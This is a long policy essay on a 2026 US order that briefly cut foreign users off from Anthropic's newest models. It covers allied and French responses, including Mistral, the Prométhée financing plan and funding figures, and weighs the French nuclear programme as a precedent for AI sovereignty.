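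Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, deal with them early, and cooperate with the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) adds that the company would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before releasing them. The Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again.

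OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. On 26 June it limited the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) on 3 August, five senators complained about decisions made "outside of public view". They wanted a law with clear standards because Executive Order 14409, the existing order on reviewing models before release, was voluntary and left many questions open. They also asked what the administration would do to avoid cutting off users in allied countries.

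The senators feared that allies and companies would hedge by adopting Chinese models. They cited the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory, which had roughly doubled after the order. That is evidence of what investors expected, but not of what any allied government had decided. The interruption was too short to show how allies would respond to a long one, but it showed that the American government could make a model unavailable in Paris or London the same evening, without warning.

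### Trusted partners at the G7

Three days after the order, G7 leaders met at Evian. The Commission had already warned that measures against dangerous models "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Delegates raised the matter with Lutnick at the opening dinner. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), they discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. One diplomat said these could be countries or companies. If Washington had chosen countries, it would have had to rank its allies again, a year after it withdrew a rule partly because that rule ranked them.

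*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to share data and to develop impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. They also asked an existing group of cyber experts to exchange more information about frontier models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session on access, after which Macron said he expected progress within weeks. The leaders did not announce a scheme, and none of their commitments obliged the United States to let an ally use a particular model.

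By mid-July Bitter could still describe the trusted partner programme only as a reported initiative. Once Lutnick had lifted the controls, partners no longer needed an exemption. His letter of 26 June still used the phrase, but for American institutions. In September the European Commission was working on its own framework for testing models before release and for trusted partner access, according to Axios (2026).

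### Pax Silica

In late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of critical minerals and other things needed to make AI systems. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* pointed out that Europeans were signing an agreement on AI supplies with a government that was denying them the best American models.

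The two policies are compatible from Washington's point of view. The United States depends on other countries for some of the components of AI systems. The most advanced chips, for example, come from Taiwanese factories that need Dutch machines. An agreement on supplies makes it harder for China to exploit this dependence, and it works better with more members. Letting more people use a powerful model, however, increases the risk that someone will misuse or steal it. The United States can therefore value an ally as a supplier without trusting everyone there with the model.

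Allies have their own reasons to join Pax Silica. They need chips and minerals too, and staying out would not have got them access to Mythos. A manager at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were concluding they should join, work with American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't". In principle, Europeans could demand access to models in return for machines and materials. The EU was sending a delegation to Washington to arrange talks covering both frontier models and chip supplies, which would give it a chance to make that demand.

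### Has Britain had better access than France or the EU?

Britain has had earlier access for testing. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had worked with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute in the weeks before it launched Fable 5. Along with private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had already jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

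The EU was in a weaker position than Britain, whose officials had tested the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model before its launch. On 1 July a spokesman for the Commission said the Commission was looking forward to more talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. It hoped to get access through Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos for cybersecurity work. In the meantime the Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

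The evidence about France is thinner. Anthropic named no French body among its testers, but it did not claim that its list was complete, and a French agency could have had an unannounced arrangement. Glasswing was also due to expand to 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and some of those organisations may be French.

Britain's advantage is also narrower than the one it gained in 1958. Testing a model lets British officials learn what it can do and prepare for attacks, but it does not give them the weights or a right to keep using it. Testing also did little for other British users. In mid-June Reuters reported that no European bank had Mythos, and it made no exception for British ones. The arrangement appears to rest on the institute's expertise and the companies' willingness to cooperate, and American law gives Britain no special status. On 12 June the order made no exception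 for the institute's staff, who were foreign nationals.

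## What is France doing to avoid depending on American AI?

On 12 June 2026, ten months before a French presidential election, an American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models. By the next day, leading contenders were warning of a "guerre de l'IA" (AI war) and calling for independence, according to Boursorama's *Guerre de l'IA, souveraineté* (2026).

President Macron was more measured. At the G7 summit in Evian, he called the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI, but said the limits were a "bad thing" and the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist". Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that he also warned against "non-cooperation between democracies". Macron still wanted access to American models, but his AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said in RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026)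 that the suspension would allow Europe to reduce its technological dependence.

In the National Assembly on 16 June, Albertini argued in *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* that AI "n'est plus un marché, c'est une arme" (is no longer a market, it's a weapon). He asked which French or European systems the country could count on the next time a foreign power cut off access. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, named no French model that could replace Mythos. He thought the order might backfire on the Americans, because their own companies had also lost access to the model, and he expected Washington to adjust it within days. The Commerce Department lifted the last controls two weeks later. On defence, Lescure said that France must depend only on itself.

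### Retailleau's nuclear comparison

Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister and a conservative candidate in 2027, wrote on X the day after the order that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", and that France must treat AI "the way we treated nuclear power". Three weeks later, in an interview on his party's website, *Sur l'IA, nous avons une fenêtre de tir de deux ans* (2026), he said that nuclear power had been a lever of sovereignty, whereas AI would be "la souveraineté même" (sovereignty itself). He said France had two years to act before it fell behind.

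Retailleau did not say whether he meant the bomb or the power stations. France built the bomb largely by itself because the Americans would not help, but most of its electricity now comes from reactors whose design it licensed from the American company Westinghouse and gradually made its own. The power stations are the better comparison for AI, where France is buying American chips and trying to build a French industry on top of them.

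He wants French-controlled data centres with a capacity of one gigawatt by 2030 and four by 2035. The industry measures AI data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. He would also move sensitive government data to a secure French cloud, make sure vital services could run while cut off from the network, and favour European suppliers in public purchasing. He puts the cost at about €25 billion over five years, or €1.9 billion a year after savings. He accepts that France would need the rest of Europe for the most advanced models.

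In the same interview, Retailleau said he uses ChatGPT and Claude every day and would soon use the assistant made by Mistral, the leading French AI company.

### What the government has decided

On 16 June, four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a further €655 million for AI. The money is part of the France 2030 investment programme and will support computing capacity, research and companies, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). Lecornu said France should not depend on the goodwill of partners "capable (...) of cutting off access", as quoted in Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development* (2026). The timing suggests a response to Washington, but VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, was about to open, and the government had presumably been preparing the announcement for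 some time.

Lecornu also promised a French chatbot for about a million state employees. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports, based on an interview with civil service minister David Amiel, that to protect sensitive data the government bars these employees from using ChatGPT and similar tools and requires a French model instead.

In the most concrete decision, the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, is ending its contract with the American data analysis company Palantir and has chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace it. This removes an American supplier from very sensitive work. Replacing Palantir is much easier than replacing Mythos, because a company can write data analysis software without training a frontier model.

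The €655 million is harder to trace. The government presented its 2027 budget bill on 1 October, and *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026) found no article in it devoted to AI and no clear sign of the money, although the government is creating a dedicated authority called ARIANE. The funds may come from money that parliament had already approved for France 2030, in which case the new bill would not need to show them, but it would be unclear how much of the €655 million is new.

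In February 2025, on the eve of a summit in Paris, Macron announced a far larger sum, €109 billion of investment in French AI. Managers, a Tunisian business magazine, reported that he compared it with Stargate, an American project of at least $500 billion, and that private companies would provide the money over several years. The sum therefore consists of pledges, which the government can encourage but cannot spend.

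One of the biggest projects is Campus IA, a planned data centre complex at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy whose constituency is nearby, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, had put in €35 billion and that the American chip company Nvidia was a partner. He expected the site to draw 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts. The public inquiry into the project was then still under way, and archaeologists were excavating the fields.

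### The audit court's verdict

France has had a national AI strategy since 2018, when the government committed more than €1 billion to it. The Cour des comptes, the state audit court, reviewed the strategy in a November 2025 report, available on the government website Vie publique. The court found that the state had made visible progress on generative AI and computing infrastructure, but that results were mixed in embedded AI, which runs inside machines such as cars and drones. The strategy had aimed for 10 to 15 per cent of the world market in embedded AI by 2025.

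The court was harsher about training people and helping ordinary businesses to adopt AI. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government, the right-wing deputy Valentin quotes its finding that the state had carried out several essential priorities to a very limited extent or not at all. He adds that nobody steered the strategy for eight months, from the national coordinator's departure in July 2025 until a successor arrived in March 2026. He attributes this to the court as well, but its report came out four months before the vacancy ended.

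These weaknesses matter for independence because French AI developers earn less to spend on their next models if French businesses adopt AI slowly or choose American products first. Valentin also asked where the government would host its chatbot for state employees, which it had not disclosed. An assistant running on American cloud servers would be only partly French.

### Mistral's models and data centres

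Three researchers who had worked for large American companies founded Mistral in April 2023. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can run them on their own machines. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026 that the company had 1,000 employees, was spending €1 billion on research that year and hoped to reach €1 billion in revenue by December (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques*, 2026).

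According to Mensch, Mistral often builds data-centre clusters of 40 megawatts. It has one of 25 megawatts in Sweden and plans one of 80 megawatts in France for 2027. Its goal is one gigawatt by 2029, which Mensch called insufficient. If Mistral met that goal mainly in France, it alone would come close to the national capacity that Retailleau wants for 2030.

Mensch says a gigawatt costs about $50 billion over five years. In March, Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*). At that exchange rate, a gigawatt costs about €43 billion, well over Retailleau's entire budget. The government's €655 million would pay for about 15 megawatts if it all went into data centres.

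Mistral is raising the money from customers and investors. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that five large European companies and institutions had bought computing capacity from Mistral years in advance: ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, CMA CGM and the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. In September Mistral raised €3 billion from investors, which it called the largest equity raise ever by a European technology company, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d'euros pour étendre sa « couche d'IA souveraine »* (2026). The deal valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, up from the €12 billion Mensch mentioned in May.

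Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's models could find every software flaw that people had credited Mythos with finding, and accused an American competitor of marketing based on fear. He gave no test results, and a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it. He also had a commercial interest in making the claim. Philippe Latombe, the deputy who chaired the inquiry, mentioned that Vincent Strubel, head of France's cybersecurity agency, had not tried Mythos himself, so the deputies had little official evidence to check the claim against.

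### What still comes from America

Asked how Europe could compete, Mensch said that it obviously could not do so without relying on suppliers from outside Europe. Mistral's chips come from Nvidia. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) points out that the supplier of the critical chips is still American even as Mistral expands, and that Microsoft has agreed to pay several billion dollars to use some of the new capacity. The deal gives Mistral a large and reliable customer, but it also means that some of Europe's best-known "sovereign" computing power will serve an American company.

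Euronews' *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026) reported in October that Nvidia was investing almost $10 billion in Europe while France pushed for AI sovereignty.

Mistral protects France against an order like the one in June. A French ministry running a Mistral model in a French data centre would not have been affected. Washington could block the sale of the next generation of chips to Mistral, but disabling the ones already installed would be much harder. If it did block sales, French users would fall behind over a few years instead of losing access in an evening.

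France also depends on foreign investment. Mensch said venture capital firms owned less than 30 per cent of Mistral, and that he would gladly have taken European ones but there weren't any. France has no large pension funds, so projects that cost tens of billions need foreign investors. He thought this acceptable if France kept control, and noted that the state investment bank, Bpifrance, had a seat on the board of Campus IA. Mistral owns only a very small share of the campus. Part of the site will supply Mistral and part will supply the giant cloud companies. By his estimate, Europe already imports 80 per cent of its digital services from those companies.

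Europe has some leverage in return, because advanced chip factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML, which works closely with Mistral. But the Dutch government, not the French one, decides on ASML's exports, and withholding the machines would soon reduce Europe's own supply of chips. Mensch preferred a less dramatic kind of leverage, arguing that a continent that exports some digital services has something to bargain with.

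France also has surplus electricity, about nine gigawatts on average by Mensch's figures, and generates roughly 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Mensch warned that American companies could afford to buy most of the surplus within two years. European law requires neutral access to the grid, so France cannot simply reserve the power for European firms.

### Arcadia and the European partners

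Building with other Europeans would spread the cost, but France has sometimes struggled to persuade them. In October 2026 it failed to win EU money for Arcadia, a military AI programme for command and control whose French participants include Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project was judged too typically French "for the time being", though around ten manufacturers from several countries were among the bidders.

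France can pay for the programme itself, and the refusal may not be final. But it is a warning to politicians who talk about French and European sovereignty as if they were the same. A Polish or Dutch official may see little advantage in depending on a French supplier instead of an American one, especially when the American product is better.

### The Prométhée plan

The most ambitious proposal comes from outside the government. Operation Prométhée, published in the review *Le Grand Continent* on 8 July 2026, set out how France could seriously enter the race to build frontier models within three years. It said France would need to raise several hundred billion euros of private capital from French savings and international investors, but did not explain the financing in detail. *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (Claret-Trentelivres, Doan and colleagues, 2026), published on 15 September,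 put the figure at €620 billion over three years and proposed a way to finance it.

Two of them, the senior civil servant Raphaël Doan and Victor Storchan, who had led AI research at Mozilla's AI company, had already written a paper on the problem with the economist Antoine Levy. *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), published by the think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, estimated that Europe had only 4 per cent of the world's computing power for AI.

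The capital would be private, so the state would not have to budget €620 billion, but it would have to persuade savers and foreign funds that a new French laboratory could earn a return while competing with established American companies. The €620 billion is about 200 times the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September, so the plan seems unrealistic, although Claret-Trentelivres and colleagues call it entirely realistic.

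The plan also assumes that France could use the money quickly. At Mensch's price, spending all €620 billion on data centres would pay for about 14 gigawatts of them. That is more than the nine gigawatts of spare electricity he described, and he did not expect Mistral to reach even one gigawatt before 2028. Some of the money would presumably go to researchers and other costs, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

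The economist Julien Pillot criticised the July version in Atlantico's *Compétition mondiale sur l'IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (2026), arguing that France lacked the finance, depended on foreign technology and risked seeing American giants capture the value. The September paper addresses the lack of finance. The other two problems are harder to solve with money, because building more data centres means buying more from Nvidia as long as it makes the best chips, and foreign investors would expect a share of any profits. The plan could give France a frontier model under its own control, which would be a real gain, but the country would still depend on American hardware.

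### How the price compares with the bomb

The first French programme law for the nuclear force, passed in December 1960, provided about 6.4 billion new francs over five years, according to Time magazine. To quantify Retailleau's comparison, the table sets that sum against Prométhée, using round figures for French national output.

| | Nuclear force, first programme law | Prométhée plan |
|---|---|---|
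| Total | 6.4 billion new francs | €620 billion |
| Period | 5 years | 3 years |
| Cost per year | 6.4 ÷ 5 = 1.28 billion new francs | 620 ÷ 3 = €207 billion |
| Annual French output | About 300 billion new francs in 1960 | About €3,000 billion today |
| Share of output | 1.28 ÷ 300 = 0.4 per cent | 207 ÷ 3,000 = 6.9 per cent |

As a share of output, Prométhée would cost about 16 times as much as the nuclear force did at the start. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 1960 law paid for only part of the force and some projects, such as the Pierrelatte enrichment plant, went well over budget. But even at three times the planned cost, the whole programme would have taken about 1.3 per cent of output a year, less than a fifth of Prométhée's share.

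Taxpayers paid for the nuclear force, and nobody expected it to make a profit. Prométhée's investors would want their money back, so the laboratory would need customers. Mensch reckoned a gigawatt of data centres, run well, could bring in about $20 billion a year. On that basis, 14 gigawatts would have to earn some $280 billion a year, more than 240 times the revenue Mistral hoped to reach in 2026.

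## Is the French bomb a good guide to what excluded allies will do about AI?

When Bruno Retailleau urged France to treat AI as it had treated nuclear power, he was using the French nuclear programme as a precedent. As an argument about allies in general, it has four premises:

1. When a leading country ranks its allies, the lower-ranked ones learn that it can withdraw their access.
2. Some of those allies can afford an alternative.
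3. They build it.
4. The leading country then loses influence over how they use the technology.

If all four are true, a country that rations its best technology among its allies ends up with less control over it. France fits this pattern fairly well, although exclusion did more to make its bomb a national project than to cause it. But France is only one case. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. She repeats a warning from some of them that a single precedent proves little, because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. She still defends such comparisons, partly because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

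### Would allies build their own?

Allies have certainly learned that Washington can withdraw their access, but not mainly from being ranked. Biden's caps on lower-tier countries never took effect, and the order of June 2026, which cut off all foreigners alike, alarmed Europeans much more. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks they overreacted. He calls the order a knee-jerk response to a reported security problem, and points out that a government trying to coerce its allies could do so with less harm to its own companies. He is probably right about the motive, but losing an AI model does a hospital or ministry the same harm whether or not Washington meant to coerce anyone.

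Washington has also declined to offer reassurance. According to Reiners, Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went there to sign the Pax Silica declaration and asked above all for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal promise. France, however, had dropped its objections to the EU joining only after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines.

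The closest nuclear parallel to the June order is Britain's exclusion in 1946. France had never had American weapons data to lose, whereas Britain had helped build the bomb before Congress outlawed the partnership. Britain then built its own bomb and used it to regain American cooperation. An ally that loses access may therefore build an alternative to regain it. The usual account of the French precedent omits this possibility.

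Whether an ally can afford an alternative depends on what it wants. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that no middle power can feasibly match what the United States and China spend on AI. The former French diplomat Buhler (2026), in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance*, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 at about $720 billion, mostly for AI. That is about a fifth of France's annual output and roughly what the Prométhée plan would spend in three years.

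A good-enough model costs far less than a frontier one. Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme, for example, adapts published models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen instead of competing with the American laboratories. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers could together preserve real choice even though none can match the United States or China on its own. So some allies can afford an alternative, but for now no single European country can afford a frontier model.

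Most countries that could have built a bomb did not. Asterisk, an American magazine, counts only three that acquired nuclear weapons after 1974: North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. It partly credits the United States, which repeated its security guarantees to allies that did not build a bomb. American Affairs, a policy journal, attributes Sweden's decision not to build one to domestic opposition and American promises. This restraint is the best evidence against the idea that excluded countries build their own, but it depends on the leading country offering something in return. Reiners wants Washington to do the same for AI by guaranteeing access, which it has so far refused to do.

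The United States would probably also keep some influence over an ally it excluded. Even after France had the bomb, American pressure led it to give up selling plutonium plants to Pakistan and South Korea. In AI, Washington would keep some control over any European developer that buys American chips, but it would no longer see how people use the models. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) points out that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model.

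The precedent is therefore a fair guide to whether allies will hedge, and a poor guide to how many will build frontier models.

### What carries over from the nuclear case

Both technologies have civil and military uses, so allies lose a lot by going without them. At the G7 summit in Evian, Macron asked for wider access to Mythos. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, he argued that Europe needed such tools to protect its critical infrastructure. The Americans were withholding a tool that Europeans could use both to attack and to defend themselves against such attacks.

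In both cases American law let the government cut off an ally, and allies resented unequal treatment. Harithas explains in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* that few second-tier countries were likely to build leading AI models, but they resented being told they could not try. Resentment does not always lead to action, though. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that the argument over access at Ankara in July remained informal. Many allies also resented American nuclear privileges in the 1960s, but only France left the integrated command.

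The United States eventually agreed to help a French programme it could not stop. *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (Hoell 2026), a study for an American weapons laboratory, traces the change. In 1963, while Kennedy's officials were still trying to absorb the British and French forces into a NATO one, Henry Kissinger asked whether the alliance could have several centres of decision that coordinated politically. He later helped to run the secret assistance to France. At a meeting in Ottawa in 1974, the NATO allies formally recognised that the British and French forces strengthened the alliance and had "a deterrent role of their own".

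Similarly, Reiners reports that in 2025 the Trump administration relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, a rival, on the grounds that refusing to sell them would only give Huawei more customers. Officials could presumably reason the same way about France, an ally.

### What does not carry over

A small nuclear force can deter a much larger one, because even a few bombs on cities would be a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even the oldest and crudest bomb matters enormously, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The contrast is basically right, though it oversimplifies the bomb, since France had one in 1960 but took well over a decade more to build a force that could survive an attack. An old AI model can still translate documents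 or write routine software, but it may be worth very little to someone defending a network against an attacker with a newer one.

McNamara complained in 1962 that small nuclear forces were expensive and prone to obsolescence. He underestimated how long people would fear an old bomb, but his complaint applies well to national AI models.

France found uranium in the Limousin, and the plutonium it made would keep for decades. Europe has to import the best AI chips, and they go out of date. According to CSIS, the 50,000 chips that the 2025 rule would have allowed a second-tier country were equivalent to only about 13,000 of the newer Nvidia chips expected that year, and by an estimated 2027 comparison, to about 6,400 of the chips then current. A country that stopped importing chips would still have a working stock, but it would fall further behind every year.

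For an ally such as France, chips may be a tighter constraint than plutonium was. A French company that obeys the law cannot smuggle chips, and Europe has no factory that could replace Taiwan's. AI Frontiers may be right about China when it argues that chip controls are easier to evade than controls on fissile material. It points out that smugglers have moved large numbers of chips there and that Chinese firms may learn to make their own.

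Private companies also own the technology and want foreign customers. In 1946 the American government controlled all nuclear weapons work, so no company lost sales when Congress shut out the British. Private investors put nearly $286 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Chicago Policy Review, while the Pentagon's contracts with four leading developers were worth up to $200 million each. Companies that depend on the world market will lobby against long exclusions, as Oracle and Nvidia did against the 2025 rule. But they can also shut foreigners out without a formal order, as OpenAI effectively did when it limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

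Allies can also get AI models from China. Chinese companies publish the weights of models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi for anyone to download, whereas no government in 1958 was giving away working bombs. Buhler says these models cost about a tenth as much as their American competitors and can run on a customer's own servers. The best of them are some months behind the leading American models, which hardly matters for most office work but could matter a great deal in cybersecurity.

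Chicago Policy Review warns that turning to China would replace one dependence with a deeper one. This is surely right for hosted Chinese services but less clear for published weights, since China cannot withdraw a copy that a European user has already downloaded. The user still depends on China for the next version, and may not know what the developers trained the model to do. Wang, in *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety*, reports that a Chinese academic has urged Beijing to make its technology indispensable to markets such as the EU, which should make Europeans cautious.

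Events have also moved faster with AI. After the McMahon Act, Britain waited twelve years for weapons cooperation to resume, and France waited about 25 years for any American help with its missiles. The June order lasted eighteen days. A break that short is a good reason to have a replacement ready, but a weak reason to start a ten-year project. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recommends that organisations regularly test switching security-critical work from online frontier models to open-weight ones hosted domestically, an option for which de Gaulle had no equivalent.

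### What the French record supports

The case for restricting allies is strongest if dangerous AI is very close. Every extra customer or data centre gives thieves another target, and an ally's security may be worse than an American laboratory's. CSIS, which opposed the tiers as designed, concedes that alienating second-tier countries might be acceptable if the United States thought human-level AI was only two or three years away.

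The French record supports restriction as a way to gain time, since American secrecy made the French bomb programme slower and more expensive but did not stop it. Secrecy was much less useful against the main rival, the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949 while American law was keeping the same secrets from Britain. In her review, Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime bomb project. An American government that shuts out allies but leaves its AI laboratories poorly protected against spies would repeat that mistake.

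Chicago Policy Review proposes conditional sharing, in which Washington would tell its allies in advance what determines their level of access, when it may restrict that access, and what protects them against a sudden cut-off. In return, allies would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents and limit onward transfers. The plan would separate use of a hosted model from possession of its weights, so an ally could get much of the benefit without being able to lose or leak the model. *Sovereign by necessity* adds advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when a government breaks the rules.

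Britain's experience supports this approach. It received designs and missiles, accepted American conditions and stayed close to American policy. But the 1958 law rewarded allies for making "substantial progress" towards a bomb, which gave France another reason to build one. An AI scheme that gave the best access to countries with their own frontier models would likewise encourage other countries to build them. It would be better to reward good security, as the 2025 rule partly did, provided that a country such as Portugal could find out what it had to improve.

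The same offer can also be worth less to one ally than to another. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who reviewed the Nassau affair for Kennedy, thought it had been insulting to offer France missiles when it lacked suitable warheads or submarines. "To give France no more was to give less", he wrote in a passage quoted by Hoell. Likewise, permission to use a powerful cybersecurity model is worth more to a country with a large agency of specialists than to one with a handful.

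Some allies may want a say in the rules as well as access to the models. Governments could agree on how to test models, which capabilities are too dangerous to release, and when one government may cut off the others. At Evian, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an international forum on testing. Al Majalla observes that whoever sets the tests and the conditions of access will hold much of the power over AI, which gives allies a good reason to want to help set them.

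A promise to consult allies before cutting off a commercial AI service resembles what de Gaulle asked for in 1958. Washington never agreed to his request, so nobody knows whether it would have satisfied him. His later demand for a veto over nuclear war anywhere was impossible to grant, but the AI promise is a much smaller request. Eisenhower's offer of a French veto over warheads stored in France suggests that a president can accept limits on a specific action. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group is another possible model. It offered influence without a vote, which was enough for West Germany but not for France.

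**European capacity inside the American supply chain** would mean buying American chips and using American models while building data centres, power supplies and expertise in Europe. *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, from the American law and economics research centre ICLE, argues for this in detail. It warns that chip supplies will remain tight through at least 2027 and that European rules excluding foreign providers would mostly hurt European users. Of four cloud providers that the European Commission chose in a recent "sovereign" procurement, only one appeared in the top three tiers of an independent ranking of AI computing services.

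The brief came out before the June order, which weakens its argument. It warned that European rules might cut Europeans off from the best American models, but within weeks the American government cut them off instead. Some independence also seems affordable on the brief's own figures. Training a model on a cluster in the ranking's third tier costs only about 15 per cent more than on one in the second. Losing access to the best American models would be far more expensive, but Europe can buy its own computing services without banning those models.

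Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, suggest a more cautious version called "AI latency". Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has the plutonium and industry to make them fairly quickly. Europe could similarly keep the people, data and computers it would need to build a good-enough model in a crisis, with several governments agreeing beforehand on what counts as a crisis. They listed sudden export restrictions as a possible trigger a month before the June order.

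France's 1952 plutonium plan was a similar and fairly cheap way to keep the option of a bomb open. Such an option would be harder to maintain in AI, because plutonium can be stored while chips and training methods go out of date. Europe would have to keep building models in normal times to be sure it could build one in an emergency.

A fully European AI system is attractive because it would survive a refusal to sell Europe chips. Building more Mistral data centres would not provide that protection, because they rely on Nvidia processors. France and 25 heads of European cloud companies have pressed the Commission for ownership rules that favour European providers. Ward-Jackson and McBride, who consider a fully European system unaffordable, cite an estimate of $300 billion and ten years for a complete European set of digital technologies. CSIS thought second-tier countries might instead cooperate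 on modest chips for particular industrial tasks, without trying to match the best.

The bomb seems to support this position, but the Plan Calcul, France's plan for a national computer industry, is a closer comparison to AI because it concerned a commercial technology that kept improving. Ten years after launching the plan, France merged its main company with one that the American firm Honeywell had controlled. Protection and public money had not made the French company competitive enough to stand alone. The uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte was more successful because its product did not have to keep up with a foreign competitor's.

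The French record therefore supports building AI inside the American supply chain while keeping a tested fallback outside it. France relied on American tankers to refuel its first nuclear bombers. Washington may not object to this approach, since the Trump administration has criticised Europe for lacking a strong AI industry, according to Axios. Kennedy's officials, by contrast, wished France would give up its nuclear force.

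### Would more national programmes make AI safer?

More national AI programmes could make it harder to agree on limits to dangerous AI and to enforce them. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both survived France's refusal to sign, but a country that refused to join an agreement on AI could do more damage. France's nuclear help to Israel took years to deliver, while a developer can make a dangerous model available worldwide within hours by publishing it.

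Cheating would also be harder to detect. American and British weather aircraft caught the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and the Modern War Institute at West Point doubts that anything equivalent will exist for advances in AI. Hatz describes a more hopeful argument by the researcher Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspectors could detect cheating if they concentrated on chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories. This approach would work best if everyone kept buying from those factories. A separate European supply chain would protect Europe from American pressure but make a future agreement harder to monitor.

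Supporters of more programmes argue that a single government should not decide who may use the most capable AI systems. An ally with its own models can fall back on them if it loses access to American ones, and its experts can judge whether an American warning about a dangerous model is genuine. Some spread of power may also help countries reach agreement. Hatz cites work by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Other countries may be equally unwilling to accept AI limits that keep the United States permanently ahead.

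France could threaten Soviet cities with a small arsenal, but a European AI model well behind the American ones would give Europe little power to resist an American government determined to misuse its lead. A model close to the frontier might give it that power, but would also add a competitor to the race. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and safety research can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

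Joint testing avoids part of this problem because it lets allies examine the strongest models without building rivals to them. Britain's AI Security Institute already does some of this testing. But for testing to restrain Washington as well as the companies, allies would need a right of access that the Commerce Department could not suspend with a single letter.
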